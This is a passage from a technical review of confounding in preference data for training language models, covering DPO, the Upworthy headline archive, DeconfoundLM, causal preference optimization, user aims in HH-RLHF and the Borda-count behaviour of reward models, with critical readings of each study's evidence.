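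Loghmani first fine-tuned SmolLM2, a small open model with 360 million parameters, to imitate the answers to 5,000 of the questions. Loghmani then trained it with DPO on 11,886 pairs of answers to other questions, with the higher-scoring answer in each pair marked as chosen. The models then answered 3,000 new questions.

| Model | Outputs containing "Happy" | Outputs containing "Monday" |
|---|---|---|
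| Base model | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 13.7% | 9.1% |
| After DPO | 21.2% | 11.8% |

The rise to 13.7% is ordinary imitation, since about one training answer in seven began with the phrase. The further rise to 21.2% came from preference training, although the pairs favored Monday answers only slightly. Among pairs with exactly one Monday answer, that answer won 958 times and lost 887 times, a win rate of 52%.

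DPO can magnify such a small lead, as in the warm-answer example. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a record of 958 to 887 corresponds to a reward gap of log(958/887), or about 0.077. Loghmani trained with $\beta = 0.1$. With that setting, the exact solution multiplies the odds of the phrase by $e^{0.77}$, or about 2.2. This would raise the phrase's rate from 13.7% to about 25%, not far above the measured figure. The calculation is rough because it treats the phrase as the only difference between the answers.

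The planted marker shows that a model trained on votes can pick up and amplify a feature that had no influence on the votes, but it doesn't show that Monday traffic produced the imbalance. A fair coin tossed 1,845 times would give a split at least this uneven about one time in ten, and the evidence is weaker still because several pairs can share the same answer. Pairing answers to the same question cancels anything that raised votes equally for all of them, which may be why the strong weekly pattern is so faint in the pairs. DPO would amplify a chance imbalance in the same way. Retraining with the phrase added to a random seventh of the answers would show how large a rise to expect without any weekday effect.

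The share of outputs with "Happy" rose by 7.5 points but the share with "Monday" rose by only 2.7, so most of the additional greetings apparently lacked "Monday". Loghmani's significance tests also treat 25 runs per method as independent, although they came from only five trained models. This hardly matters for "Happy" because the increase is so large, but the evidence for an increase in "Monday" is weaker than the p-value of 0.003 would indicate.

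Real answers contain no marker as obvious as the planted phrase. They may contain weaker traces of the day, such as a mention of the weekend, but we cannot use a planted phrase to measure how strong those traces are.

In this experiment the confounder was hidden only from the training procedure, because Stack Exchange records when people post. If only answers from the same weekday had been paired, the phrase would have appeared in both answers or in neither, and DPO could not have learned to favor it. Exposure is harder to deal with because early answers have more time to collect views and votes. Without view counts for each answer, a developer cannot tell whether an answer got more votes because it was better or because more people saw it.

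### Headlines with a known truth

Upworthy, a US media company, tested its headlines by showing visitors randomly chosen combinations of headline and image for the same article and counting the clicks on each. The company's archive holds 32,487 such tests, and Loghmani used the 17,682 in which only the headline varied.

Loghmani built two training sets from these tests. The experimental set had 24,842 pairs of headlines, each pair from the same test and with a statistically significant difference in clicks. The other set imitated the data of a publisher that had never run a test. To build it, Loghmani kept one randomly chosen headline from each training test, with its click rate, and discarded the rest. Loghmani then trained a predictor on each set. Both predictors used text representations from Pythia, a family of open language models, with a small trainable layer on top. The first learned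 to predict which headline in a pair had won, and the second learned to predict a headline's click rate.

Both predictors then ranked the headlines in 8,387 new pairs from randomised tests. With the largest Pythia model, the predictor trained on experiments had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.82, and the one trained on single headlines had an AUC of 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Ordinary click records therefore contained a good deal of information about headlines.

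Confounding accounts for an unknown part of the gap. A month with an election or a major sporting event brings different readers and different headlines, so topical words can seem to attract clicks that are due to the change in readers. The training sets also differed in size, with 7,285 headlines in the simulated log and 27,745 in the experimental set. The significance filter gave the experimental set cleaner labels, and the two predictors minimised different losses. Training the pairwise predictor on a random quarter of its headlines would remove the difference in size. Converting all 27,745 headlines into single records would show how much of the gap remains when the log is large.

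Both predictors improved from the smallest Pythia model to the largest, while the gap between them stayed about the same. A larger model represents text better, which helps with either kind of data, but it has no more information about how a second headline would have performed on the same article. The amount of training data also stayed fixed, so either sample size or confounding could explain the steady gap.

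A real publisher's log would probably be more confounded than this one. An editor picks the headline that looks best for the expected audience, using judgments that nobody writes down. Loghmani picked the surviving headline at random, which removed that source of confounding and left only the differences between articles and dates.

Matias (2024), one of the archive's creators, reported that about 22% of its tests were probably not properly randomised. The *Correction to the Upworthy Research Archive* lists 7,004 affected tests, which ran between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014. The most likely cause is a cache, a server that stores copies of pages to cope with heavy traffic. It seems to have stored one version of a page and shown it to everyone until the copy expired, after which visitors got the next version. Visitors at different times of day then saw different headlines, which made time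 a confounder within the tests.

Engineers and researchers had found nothing wrong in the code that assigned the headlines, because the cache belonged to an outside company. Unequal view counts across versions eventually revealed the problem. Seven research teams had published causal findings from the archive, and Matias knows of none that changed materially when the teams left out the doubtful tests. Loghmani describes starting from all 32,487 tests and does not mention excluding the doubtful ones. Given the earlier reanalyses, this is unlikely to change the overall result, but some of the pairs used as ground truth may be mislabeled.

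### Choosing a setting on confounded data

Loghmani controlled overfitting with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the squared weights of the trainable layer. A larger $\lambda$ forces a simpler predictor. The usual way to choose $\lambda$ is to try several values and keep the one with the lowest error on validation data, which the predictor has not trained on. For the largest model, the lowest validation error on logged headlines came at $\lambda = 18{,}000$, but the best ranking of the randomised pairs came at $\lambda = 50{,}000$.

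The validation headlines had the same confounding as the training headlines. Average click rates by month correlated at 96% to 97% between the sets, so a predictor that had learned which months and topics drew clicks also did well in validation. That knowledge doesn't help choose between two headlines that ran on the same article at the same time. As $\lambda$ increased, the predictor's monthly averages at first tracked the real ones more closely and then less closely, and the best test results came at values of $\lambda$ well past that decline.

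Some of the difference between the two values of $\lambda$ might have appeared even without confounding. A strong penalty pulls every prediction toward the average, which worsens the squared error used in validation but doesn't affect ranking as long as the order stays the same. The weaker monthly pattern at the better setting is therefore more persuasive evidence than the two values alone.

Larger models generally needed a stronger penalty, and with $\lambda$ held fixed, a larger model could rank the pairs worse than a smaller one. So a developer who reuses a small model's setting may lose some of the benefit of a larger model. A randomised sample too small for training can still help analysts choose such settings and the assumed strength of a hidden confounder.

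### Subtracting the effect of a recorded confounder

Loghmani's proposed correction, DeconfoundLM, starts from a case like Airbnb listing titles. Listings with "affordable" in the title may get more bookings because their prices are low. A model trained on the bookings could then use the word in the title for a luxury riverside house. The price is recorded, so a developer can try to remove its effect from the booking data before training.

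Let $v$ be the recorded response, such as a booking rate or click rate, and let $c$ be the recorded confounder. DeconfoundLM assumes that the response is a sum:

$$v = q(x,y) + h(c) + \varepsilon$$

Here $q(x,y)$ is the contribution of text $y$ in context $x$, $h(c)$ is the contribution of the confounder, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The developer estimates $h$ and subtracts the estimate from each recorded response, which leaves $v - \hat h(c)$. The developer then trains a reward model to predict this corrected response and uses reinforcement learning to train the language model against that reward model.

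The difficult step is estimating $h$, and Loghmani's simulation with sports headlines illustrates why. In the simulation a headline's quality is its sentiment $s$, which is higher for more cheerful headlines, and the response is $v = s + 0.1p$ plus noise, where $p$ is the popularity of the topic. Loghmani computed popularity mainly from the region of the team that the original headline names: 1 for the West Coast, 2 for the center and 3 for the East Coast. In the easier version, popularity has no other connection with sentiment. In the harder, "entangled" version, sad events attract more attention, so that $p = k - 10.5s$ plus noise, where $k$ is the regional number. Substituting this into the response gives

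$$v = s + 0.1(k - 10.5s) + \text{noise} = -0.05s + 0.1k + \text{noise}$$

Cheerful headlines now get slightly lower responses on average, even though each one-point increase in sentiment raises the response by one point when popularity stays the same. Training a model on the raw responses therefore doesn't reward it for writing cheerfully.

An ordinary regression of response on popularity would not fix this. A one-point rise in popularity adds 0.1 to the response, but when the rise comes from a sadder event, sentiment is about 0.095 lower, which nearly cancels the increase. The estimated effect of popularity would be close to zero, so there would be almost nothing to subtract.

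Loghmani instead estimated the effect with an instrumental variable. Region is a natural candidate for the instrument in this simulation if headlines about different regions are equally cheerful. East Coast teams are then two points more popular than West Coast teams and have responses 0.2 higher, so the estimated effect is 0.1 per point of popularity, which is correct. The instrument is used here to estimate the effect of popularity, which is recorded, and not the effect of the text.

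The following figures are the average sentiment of 3,000 generated headlines.

| Training signal | Popularity unrelated to sentiment | Popularity entangled with sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Raw response | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Raw response, with popularity in the prompt | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Raw response, with popularity in the final layer | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| DeconfoundLM | 0.84 | 0.85 |
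| True sentiment plus noise | 0.88 | 0.88 |

In the entangled version, the model trained on raw responses also named East Coast teams in an average of 1,119 of its 3,000 headlines, compared with 490 for DeconfoundLM. Giving the reward model the popularity figure did not fix the problem. In principle it could have, because sentiment still has its full effect among topics of equal popularity, but this training procedure did not use that information.

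The correction also depends on a causal assumption that the data cannot confirm. In Loghmani's account, a sad event makes the topic popular and the headline gloomy. If gloomy headlines themselves attracted the larger audience, the same equation would describe the data, but writing cheerfully really would lower the response, and the model trained on raw responses would be right. A developer needs to know that the topic's popularity was determined before anyone wrote the headline.

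In the Upworthy data, click rates may vary by month because the audience or the editors changed. If better editors wrote better headlines in some months, subtracting the monthly average would remove some of the quality differences a model should learn. This is one reason Loghmani tested DeconfoundLM only in simulation.

DeconfoundLM needs a record of the confounder and a credible way to estimate its effect. It also assumes that the confounder adds the same amount regardless of the text, and that the remaining noise averages to zero for every combination of recorded facts. The last assumption rules out unrecorded confounders, so the method cannot correct for them. For example, it could not subtract the effect of popularity if nobody had recorded it.

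*Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues) has the same limit, because it adjusts DPO for factors such as topic, style and the user's aims only as far as a developer can observe them. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) makes a similar point about the standard methods for handling differences between training data and later use, which address the observable part of the difference but not the unobserved part.

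### Randomised data as an anchor

Random assignment removes confounding even from variables that nobody recorded, and Lin and colleagues based causal preference optimization (CPO) on this. They point out that crowdsourcing platforms often assign texts to annotators at random, so many existing collections of ratings are already randomised experiments.

CPO aims to maximise $V(\pi)$, the average response if random members of the population read texts that the policy $\pi$ wrote. The experiment did not show them those texts. It showed each text $y$ with a known probability $\rho(y)$, so inverse propensity weighting can make up for the difference:

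$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\rho}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}\,v\right]$$

Suppose an experiment shows texts A and B equally often, and readers give A an average of 70 points and B an average of 40. For a policy that writes A 80% of the time, A's weight is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and B's is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The estimate is the average of 1.6 × 70 and 0.4 × 40, which is 64, the same average readers would give if the policy served them. Training then raises the estimate, here by making the policy write A more often.

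CPO requires no information about the readers, so an unrecorded trait does no harm. It does require random assignment, known assignment probabilities, and overlap, meaning that the policy must not generate texts that the experiment could never have shown. Strictly speaking, overlap fails for any fixed list of texts, because a language model gives some probability to every possible sentence. Lin and colleagues expect this to matter little in practice, since developers usually fine-tune the model on the same kind of text first.

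The disadvantage of CPO is that it can't use the much larger confounded log. Doubly robust CPO (DR-CPO) adds that log through an outcome model $\hat g(y)$, which predicts readers' response to a text:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\rho}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}\,\big(v - \hat g(y)\big)\right]$$

The first term is the average response that the outcome model predicts for the policy's texts. The second uses the experiment to measure the errors in those predictions and adds their weighted average. Suppose an outcome model trained on a confounded log predicts 40 points for text A and 60 for B, which is the wrong order. For the policy above, the predicted average is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 44. In the experiment, the predictions are 30 points too low for A and 20 too high for B. The weighted average of these errors is (1.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 20)/2 = 20, and adding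 it to 44 gives the correct value of 64.

The method is doubly robust, meaning that its estimate is unbiased if either the assignment probabilities or the outcome model is correct. If the probabilities are correct, the second term removes any bias in the outcome model. Wrong weights add no bias when the outcome model is correct, because its errors average to zero for each text. A good outcome model also makes the estimate more precise, because the weights then multiply small errors instead of whole responses.

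Lin and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. In one dataset, readers saw a text assembled from randomly chosen passages, then rated from 0 to 100 how far the United States should support Hong Kong during the protests of 2019–2020. To imitate extreme confounding, the researchers reversed the sign of every rating, turning 60 into −60, and trained the outcome models on the result. The experimental part of DR-CPO kept the correct ratings. A method that relied on the outcome model alone did significantly worse than it had with clean data. DR-CPO improved somewhat, and the researchers don't explain why.

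Reversing all the responses severely tests whether the experiment can correct a bad outcome model. The test reveals little about the effect of faults in the experiment itself, for which only the outcome model could compensate. The researchers also estimated the assignment probabilities with a language model, because this worked better in practice than using the known values. The proof that the method is unbiased with any outcome model assumes correct probabilities, so it does not fully cover the version they tested.

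GPT-4 judged which outputs were better. Its agreement with human judges was low, at 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the human judges agreed with one another even less, at 0.17. The comparisons can therefore show an average difference over hundreds of pairs, but a single verdict is weak evidence.

An outcome model does not always help. With clean data, DR-CPO did better than CPO on a hate-speech dataset, with an estimated reward of 0.245 against 0.230. On the Hong Kong texts, CPO did better, scoring 26.0 against 25.2. A method that used only the outcome model scored 22.3 there, below the 24.5 of a model that had only imitated the texts. The outcome model for Hong Kong was a simple regression on categories of words, and it predicted readers' answers poorly.

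Without randomised data, DR-CPO can still be unbiased if the outcome model accounts for every confounder, which again requires that all of them were recorded. Lin and colleagues concede that the full set is rarely known for text, so forum votes alone are not enough. A forum could, however, show randomly chosen answers to a small share of its visitors, record their reactions, and use the existing votes for the outcome model. As published, CPO works on single texts with numerical responses, and Lin and colleagues leave the extension to pairs for later work.

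Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, reach the same division of labor for a different task, comparing models that users choose for themselves. A reader who likes concise prose may pick a model known for it and then rate its summaries generously. Their design reruns each candidate model on stored prompts and scores the new outputs with a function learned from a small experiment in which chance assigned the models. In symbols, the value of model $a$ on prompt $x$ is

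$$\text{value}(x,a) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim a(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_{\text{exp}}(x,y)\big]$$

where $r_{\text{exp}}(x,y)$ is the average rating of output $y$ to prompt $x$ in the experiment. The large log does not appear in the formula. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the experiment and the reruns are enough to identify the value, and use the log only to reduce the error of the estimate. Without the experiment, no amount of logged data would identify it.

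They compared six ways of estimating the scoring function, from ignoring the log to relying on it entirely, and none was best in every case. The log helped most when the experiment was small and when the patterns in the log matched the outcome of interest. Their proof relies on the sampling condition, so it doesn't cover a model with an unlogged memory of the user. It also doesn't cover multi-turn conversations.

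### Instruments for text

When nobody can assign texts at random, an instrument might still provide some random variation. In 2024, Yu Xia and colleagues proposed causality-aware alignment, a method they describe as using the reward model as an instrument. Frauen and colleagues cite it as an instrumental-variable approach to confounding in alignment.

For each training example, the method makes a simple comparison between the reward for the output of the model in training and the reward for the original model's output. Examples with a large difference get more weight in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF. In peer reviews collected by ACL ARR (2024), a reviewing service for conferences on language technology, a reviewer and the area chair both described the method as a weight on each example's loss. Xia accepted that description but argued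 that the causal account of text generation behind the method was also a contribution.

The weighting helped in small experiments. With GPT-2 and a standard penalty for moving away from the original model, the toxicity score was 0.049, compared with 0.083 for ordinary PPO, and the text was about equally fluent. Without the penalty, the scores were 0.025 and 0.034, respectively. The weights improved training toward the chosen reward, but these results do not establish whether the reward itself was free of confounding.

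For logged feedback, that second question matters most. An instrument must be independent of the hidden confounder, but a reward model trained on past votes is not, because it has learned from whatever influenced those votes. If easily pleased users received the warm answers, the reward model will favor warmth, and the new weights may make the policy learn warmth even faster. Causality-aware alignment requires no record of the users, but it requires a reward model that the developer already trusts. It targets biases that a model picks up from its training text and prompts, and it does not help when a hidden confounder has distorted the feedback used to train the reward model.

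A conventional instrument for text would be a random nudge to the writer. Imagine a help desk that reminds a randomly chosen half of its agents to keep replies short. The agents still use private knowledge about each customer, so the length of a reply remains confounded. The reminder does not depend on that knowledge. If it makes replies 20 words shorter on average and raises approval by 2 percentage points, the estimated gain is 0.1 points for each word removed, even though nobody recorded what the agents knew. (This is an average over the replies that the reminder changed, and other replies might behave differently.)

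The estimate is correct only if the reminder affects approval only through length. An agent trying to be brief may also leave out a greeting or a warning, and the calculation would attribute the effect of those omissions to length. *Learning Treatment Representations for Downstream Instrumental Variable Regression* (2025) describes the general problem. Text has too many properties to analyze each one with an instrument, so an analyst first compresses it into a few numbers. If the compression drops a property that the instrument changes and readers care about, the instrument is no longer valid, because it also affects the outcome through a property missing from the analysis.

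Analyzing more properties requires more instruments. In a linear model, separating the effects of length, warmth and accuracy takes at least three nudges that shift these properties in different proportions, so one reminder is not enough. The help desk would have to plan and record those nudges before the replies entered the log.

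## Users who write their own prompts and judge the answers

In a chat service, users write the prompts and judge the model's answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that this can confound a preference log, because a user's aim may shape both the prompt and how they judge the answer.

In their example, medical experts ask more niche questions than other users. Those questions get answers full of jargon, which the experts also prefer because of their profession. A reward model trained on the log could learn to favor jargon for everyone.

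Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat the prompt $X$ and the answers $Y$ and $Y'$ together as the treatment. Unconfoundedness then requires that people who wrote one prompt would judge any given pair the same way as people who wrote another prompt. This condition fails if a user's aim $U$ affects both the prompt and the judgment. They propose estimating a separate preference for each aim, $\mathbb{E}[L(x;y,y') \mid U=u]$. This requires a record of every user's aim, and users with each aim must have judged every kind of prompt and answer.

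### Two aims and two kinds of prompt

In one part of Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset, people asked an assistant for help and judged which of two replies was more helpful. In the other part, they tried to provoke harmful behavior and judged which reply was less harmful. The type of prompt therefore always matches the rater's aim.

Separating the prompt type from the rater's aim requires judgments that the human raters did not make, such as which reply to an ordinary request is less harmful. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, had obtained such judgments from GPT-3.5, using instructions based on those for the human raters. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar mixed original and synthetic judgments into six training sets of 30,000 comparisons, with equal numbers for each aim. The parameter $\rho = P(\text{type}(X) = U)$ is the share of comparisons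 in which the prompt type matches the rater's aim. At $\rho = 1$ they always match, as in the original data, and at $\rho = 0.5$ the prompt type does not help predict the aim.

They trained three reward models, each of which takes the rater's aim and Llama 3 8B's numerical representation of the text as input. The base model feeds both into a single network. The multihead model first condenses the text with a shared network $g$, then scores the result with a separate network $f_u$ for each aim, so that $r(x,y,u) = f_u(g(x,y))$. The adversarial model adds a network that predicts the aim from the condensed text, and trains $g$ to make that prediction fail. This should remove information about the prompt type that the scores might otherwise rely on.

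The table gives accuracy in percent on new comparisons, where guessing would score 50.

| $\rho$ in training | Base, mismatched | Multihead, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Base, matched | Multihead, matched | Adversarial, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 | 60.9 | 66.0 | 66.3 |
| 0.7 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.3 | 62.5 | 67.2 | 67.6 |
| 0.9 | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 64.2 | 67.9 | 68.4 |
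| 1.0 | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 64.1 | 67.9 | 68.4 |

At $\rho = 1$ all three models scored just below 55% on mismatched cases, and the two more elaborate designs did slightly worse than the base model. No design can learn how helpfulness raters judge provocative prompts from a log in which those raters never saw one. At $\rho = 0.9$, with about 3,000 mismatched comparisons in training, the adversarial model reached 58.9%.

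On mismatched cases, the multihead model beat the base model by 2.9 points at $\rho = 0.5$, where aim and prompt type are not linked, but by only 0.4 points at $\rho = 0.9$. It seems to be a better reward model generally, so its lead is weak evidence that its design is robust to the link, though Kobalczyk and van der Schaar interpret it that way. The evidence for the adversarial part is stronger, since its additional gain grew from 0.8 points at $\rho = 0.5$ to 2.6 points at $\rho = 0.9$.

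A change of labeler may explain some of the drop on mismatched cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe using GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the data with the opposite aim, so the matched half presumably kept its human labels. When GPT-3.5 labeled with the same aim as the human raters, it agreed with them 63% of the time. A model trained at $\rho = 1$ would then have been trained on human labels, and only its mismatched test would have used GPT-3.5's labels. Having GPT-3.5 label the matched cases too would show how much of the drop comes from the change of labeler.

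Every model also received the aim as an input, so the aim was not a hidden confounder. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that real logs seldom contain it. Once the aim is known, the problem that remains at $\rho = 1$ is a complete failure of overlap.

### Too few pairs in conflict

Their UltraFeedback experiment, in which a fixed rule generated the preferences, also concerns overlap. The more strongly truthfulness and instruction-following were correlated in training, the worse the reward model did on test pairs with the reverse pattern.

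Let $\delta_1$ be how much more truthful the first answer is than the second, and $\delta_2$ how much better it follows instructions. The first answer wins if $\tfrac14\delta_1 + \tfrac34\delta_2$ is positive. When one answer is better on both counts, it wins under any positive weights, so the pair gives no information about the weights. Only pairs in which one answer is more truthful and the other follows instructions better can show how much each property counts.

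If the differences follow a normal distribution with correlation $r$, the share of conflicting pairs is

$$\frac12 - \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

The share of informative pairs is 50% at zero correlation and about 14% at 0.9, so of 15,000 training pairs, roughly 7,500 would be informative in the first case and 2,200 in the second. The reversed test set consisted entirely of conflicting pairs, which are harder to judge because one advantage partly offsets the other. This probably explains why accuracy was lower on that set even when the training correlation was zero.

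Unlike confounding, this problem would eventually disappear with more data of the same kind, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar themselves point out.

### Whose preference the log records

In the medical example, whether a user's aim really confounds the log depends on how the service produced the answers. If a model sampled both answers from the recorded prompt alone, people who sent the same prompt are comparable whichever pair they saw, and the log gives

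$$\mathbb{E}[L \mid X=x, Y=y, Y'=y'] = \mathbb{E}[L(x;y,y') \mid X=x]$$

The right side is the share who would choose $y$ among people who write prompt $x$. It is a causal quantity, but it describes only those people.

Suppose experts are 10% of all users but 90% of those who ask a certain niche question. Experts choose the technical answer 80% of the time and other users 20%. Among people who ask the question, the technical answer is chosen 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% of the time. If all users judged the same pair of answers, it would be chosen only 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26% of the time. A service that answers the people who ask should use the 74% figure. That figure would mislead a hospital that put the model in an app for patients, because a much larger share of the people asking would be laypeople.

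The disagreement is partly about what counts as the treatment. Frauen and colleagues define it as the pair of answers alone and treat the prompt as an observed confounder, which an analyst can adjust for. Under that definition, the medical log has no hidden confounding. The adjustment is still difficult because few prompts recur, so a reward model has to pool similar ones. If it pools too broadly, it may apply the experts' preference for jargon to laypeople's questions.

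Siththaranjan and colleagues found a benign case of this when they first trained on the original HH-RLHF labels. The models learned to recognize the type of prompt, and scored answers to provocative prompts by harmlessness and answers to ordinary ones by helpfulness. The developer of a general assistant would probably want that. The same pattern in the log causes the failure at $\rho = 1$ only when someone uses the model to predict how people who would not have written the prompt would judge the answers.

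Real users' traits probably determine their prompts much less completely. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who wrote their own prompts and rated answers from 21 models. Gender, age, region, ethnicity and religion had some significant links with the topics people raised, but people of varied backgrounds contributed to every topic. Asking people to discuss their values or a controversy also significantly changed what they wrote. HH-RLHF is an extreme case of this, because its two groups of raters had different instructions. A person's aim at the time may shape a prompt more than a demographic trait does, but PRISM doesn't settle how strongly.

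Developers could prevent the transfer problem by having randomly chosen raters judge answers to other people's prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also suggest asking users to explain their choices, which might reveal their aims. Such information is rare. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised training, finds few datasets suitable for learning individual preferences.

True confounding arises when the user influences the answer in a way that the log doesn't record. An unlogged memory or style setting can cause this, as can the user's choice of model, which Jin and Syrgkanis studied.

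PRISM's design shows how a conversation can reintroduce confounding. Up to four models answer a participant's opening prompt, and the one with the highest rating then answers every later prompt. From the second turn on, each model's ratings come only from people who already preferred it. A model that a tenth of participants love and the rest dislike could still get high ratings in later turns. The opening ratings avoid this problem because they precede the selection. Analysts can still fairly compare two answers from the same model in a later turn if they treat the whole conversation so far as the prompt.

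### Averaging over people who disagree

Even if the answers people see are assigned at random, the judgments of people who want different things still have to be combined. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" for anything that affects the feedback but is not an input to the reward model. A hidden confounder is a special case that also affects which answers people see. In their example, a college-advice chatbot asks its customers whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most of the customers are well off and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which greatly harms the students who need it.

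They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model combines such judgments by the Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other candidate answers:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short version. At the best fit, the slope of the loss with respect to each score is zero, which means that

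$$\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))\big] = \text{Borda}(y)$$

The left side always rises with $r(y)$, so the answer with the higher Borda count must have the higher reward.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequences with three answers. Each rater chooses the answer in a pair that is worth more to them. The Borda counts below treat an answer's comparison with itself as half a win. The last column shows the Bradley–Terry rewards that fit these choices, with C's reward set to zero.

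| Answer | Worth to raters | Average worth | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 to 60% of raters, 0 to the rest | 6.0 | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| B | 3 to 90% of raters, 1 to the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| C | 2 to everyone | 2.0 | 0.33 | 0 |

A is worth the most on average and beats each of the others 60% of the time. But B beats C 90% of the time, so B gets the highest fitted reward. These rewards imply that B would beat A in 54% of comparisons, although it actually wins 40%. If the reference policy gives all three answers equal probability, a policy trained on these rewards at $\beta = 0.1$ writes B about 81% of the time and A about 19%.

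The result also depends on which answers the developer compares. Without C, A would beat B by 60% to 40% and get the higher reward. Halpern and colleagues warn that generated answers often include many near-copies, and that the number of copies can change the ranking even when nobody's preferences change. They also note that the Borda count favors answers most people find acceptable, which critics think rewards blandness. Many developers reduce the votes on each pair to a majority verdict before training. This amounts to using the Copeland rule instead, which counts head-to-head victories and would put A first.

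Comparisons are not enough, in general, to determine an answer's average worth, because they do not record how strongly people feel. If half the raters prefer one answer and half prefer the other, the recorded choices are the same whichever half cares more. Numerical ratings contain some of this information, and PRISM collected them on a scale from 1 to 100. However, Kirk and colleagues concede that ratings are less comparable between people than rankings are.

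A reward model can at least learn where people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on HH-RLHF after switching half the labels to the opposite aim, so that the prompt no longer revealed the aim, and they did not give the reward models the aim as input. This corresponds to $\rho = 0.5$ with the aim hidden, so there is hidden context but no confounding.

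The test used 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into harmful behavior. A reward model trained only on harmlessness judgments scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7% of pairs, one trained only on helpfulness did so in 52.4%, and an ordinary model trained on a mixture of both did so in 25.1%. The better version of the new method lowered the mixed model's rate to 13.4% when it scored each answer near the bottom of its predicted range, but the rate was 32.1% when it used the average of the range. The improvement therefore came from a cautious decision rule that gives objections extra weight, and it is up to the developer to decide whether they deserve it.

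### Causal DPO

Le and colleagues try to correct for user aims and similar factors directly in DPO. Their Causal DPO starts from the standard adjustment formula, which averages the preferences of each group using fixed group weights:

$$P(L \mid do(x,y_1,y_2)) = \sum_u P(L \mid x,y_1,y_2,u)\,P(u)$$

In HH-RLHF, $u$ is the rater's aim. In the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which infers preferences between Reddit answers from votes, $u$ is the forum, one of 18. When there are few groups, Le and colleagues weight them equally. In the medical example, weighting experts and others equally would lower the technical answer's win rate from the logged 74% to 50%.

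The training procedure does not carry out this adjustment. It inserts each factor value $u_k$ into the prompt as text, computes the DPO loss, and averages over the $K$ values:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{h_\theta(x,u_k,y_w)}{h_\theta(x,u_k,y_l)}\Big)\right]$$

The procedure keeps the same chosen answer $y_w$ whichever value it inserts. In the medical example, it would train on everyone's choices with the word "expert" in the prompt, and then on the same choices with "non-expert". The best fit is 74% in both cases, so the average is also 74%. The model learns to ignore the inserted word, and the logged preference remains unadjusted. A correct adjustment would fit the experts' choices with "expert" in the prompt and the other users' choices with "non-expert" before averaging.

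Correcting the procedure would not be enough, because the data lack the necessary judgments. In the original HH-RLHF data, each type of prompt goes with one aim, which is the $\rho = 1$ case that left every reward model below 55%. A Reddit post likewise belongs to one forum, so nobody voted on it as a member of another. Equal weights may also be undesirable. One of Le and colleagues' examples of a provocative prompt is a request to explain how to hack a phone. Equal weighting would give raters who care only about helpfulness half the say in how the model responds.

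Causal DPO outperformed ordinary DPO on most of the reported measures. With the largest model tested, Qwen2.5-3B, the share of held-out pairs ranked correctly rose from 60.2% to 62.9% on HH-RLHF and from 58.6% to 64.5% on SHP. All the reported accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test set of 256 pairs. If so, the gains are 7 and 15 pairs. The held-out pairs also came from the same logs as the training pairs and have the same confounding, so successfully adjusting for it could easily lower this score. A higher score is therefore not evidence that the adjustment worked.

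Le and colleagues also had other language models compare the trained models' answers with the answers people had chosen in the datasets. For Qwen2.5-3B on SHP, Causal DPO's win rate was 55.5% against 55.0% for DPO with one judge, and 62.2% against 48.2% with another. On HH-RLHF with the first judge, Causal DPO did slightly worse than DPO, at 57.5% against 58.2%. The researchers asked the judges only which answer was more helpful, even for provocative prompts. In one example in the paper, a user planning phishing scams asked whether password-cracking software was easy to use. The Causal DPO model said it was, and the judge preferred this to the answer from the dataset.

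The gains may come from training on several versions of each prompt, which can make a model less sensitive to wording. Replacing the factor names with random words would test this.

Le and colleagues suggest that language models might in future infer factors that nobody recorded. An aim inferred from the prompt alone would be the same for everyone who sent that prompt, so it could not supply the missing judgments by people with other aims.

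## Preferred and rejected answers written by different models

Developers can also build preference data without human judgments by having a large model and a small model answer each prompt and marking the large model's answer as preferred. Users' moods and memories cannot distort these labels, but the generator (the model that wrote an answer) is a confounder because it determines both the answer's style and its label.

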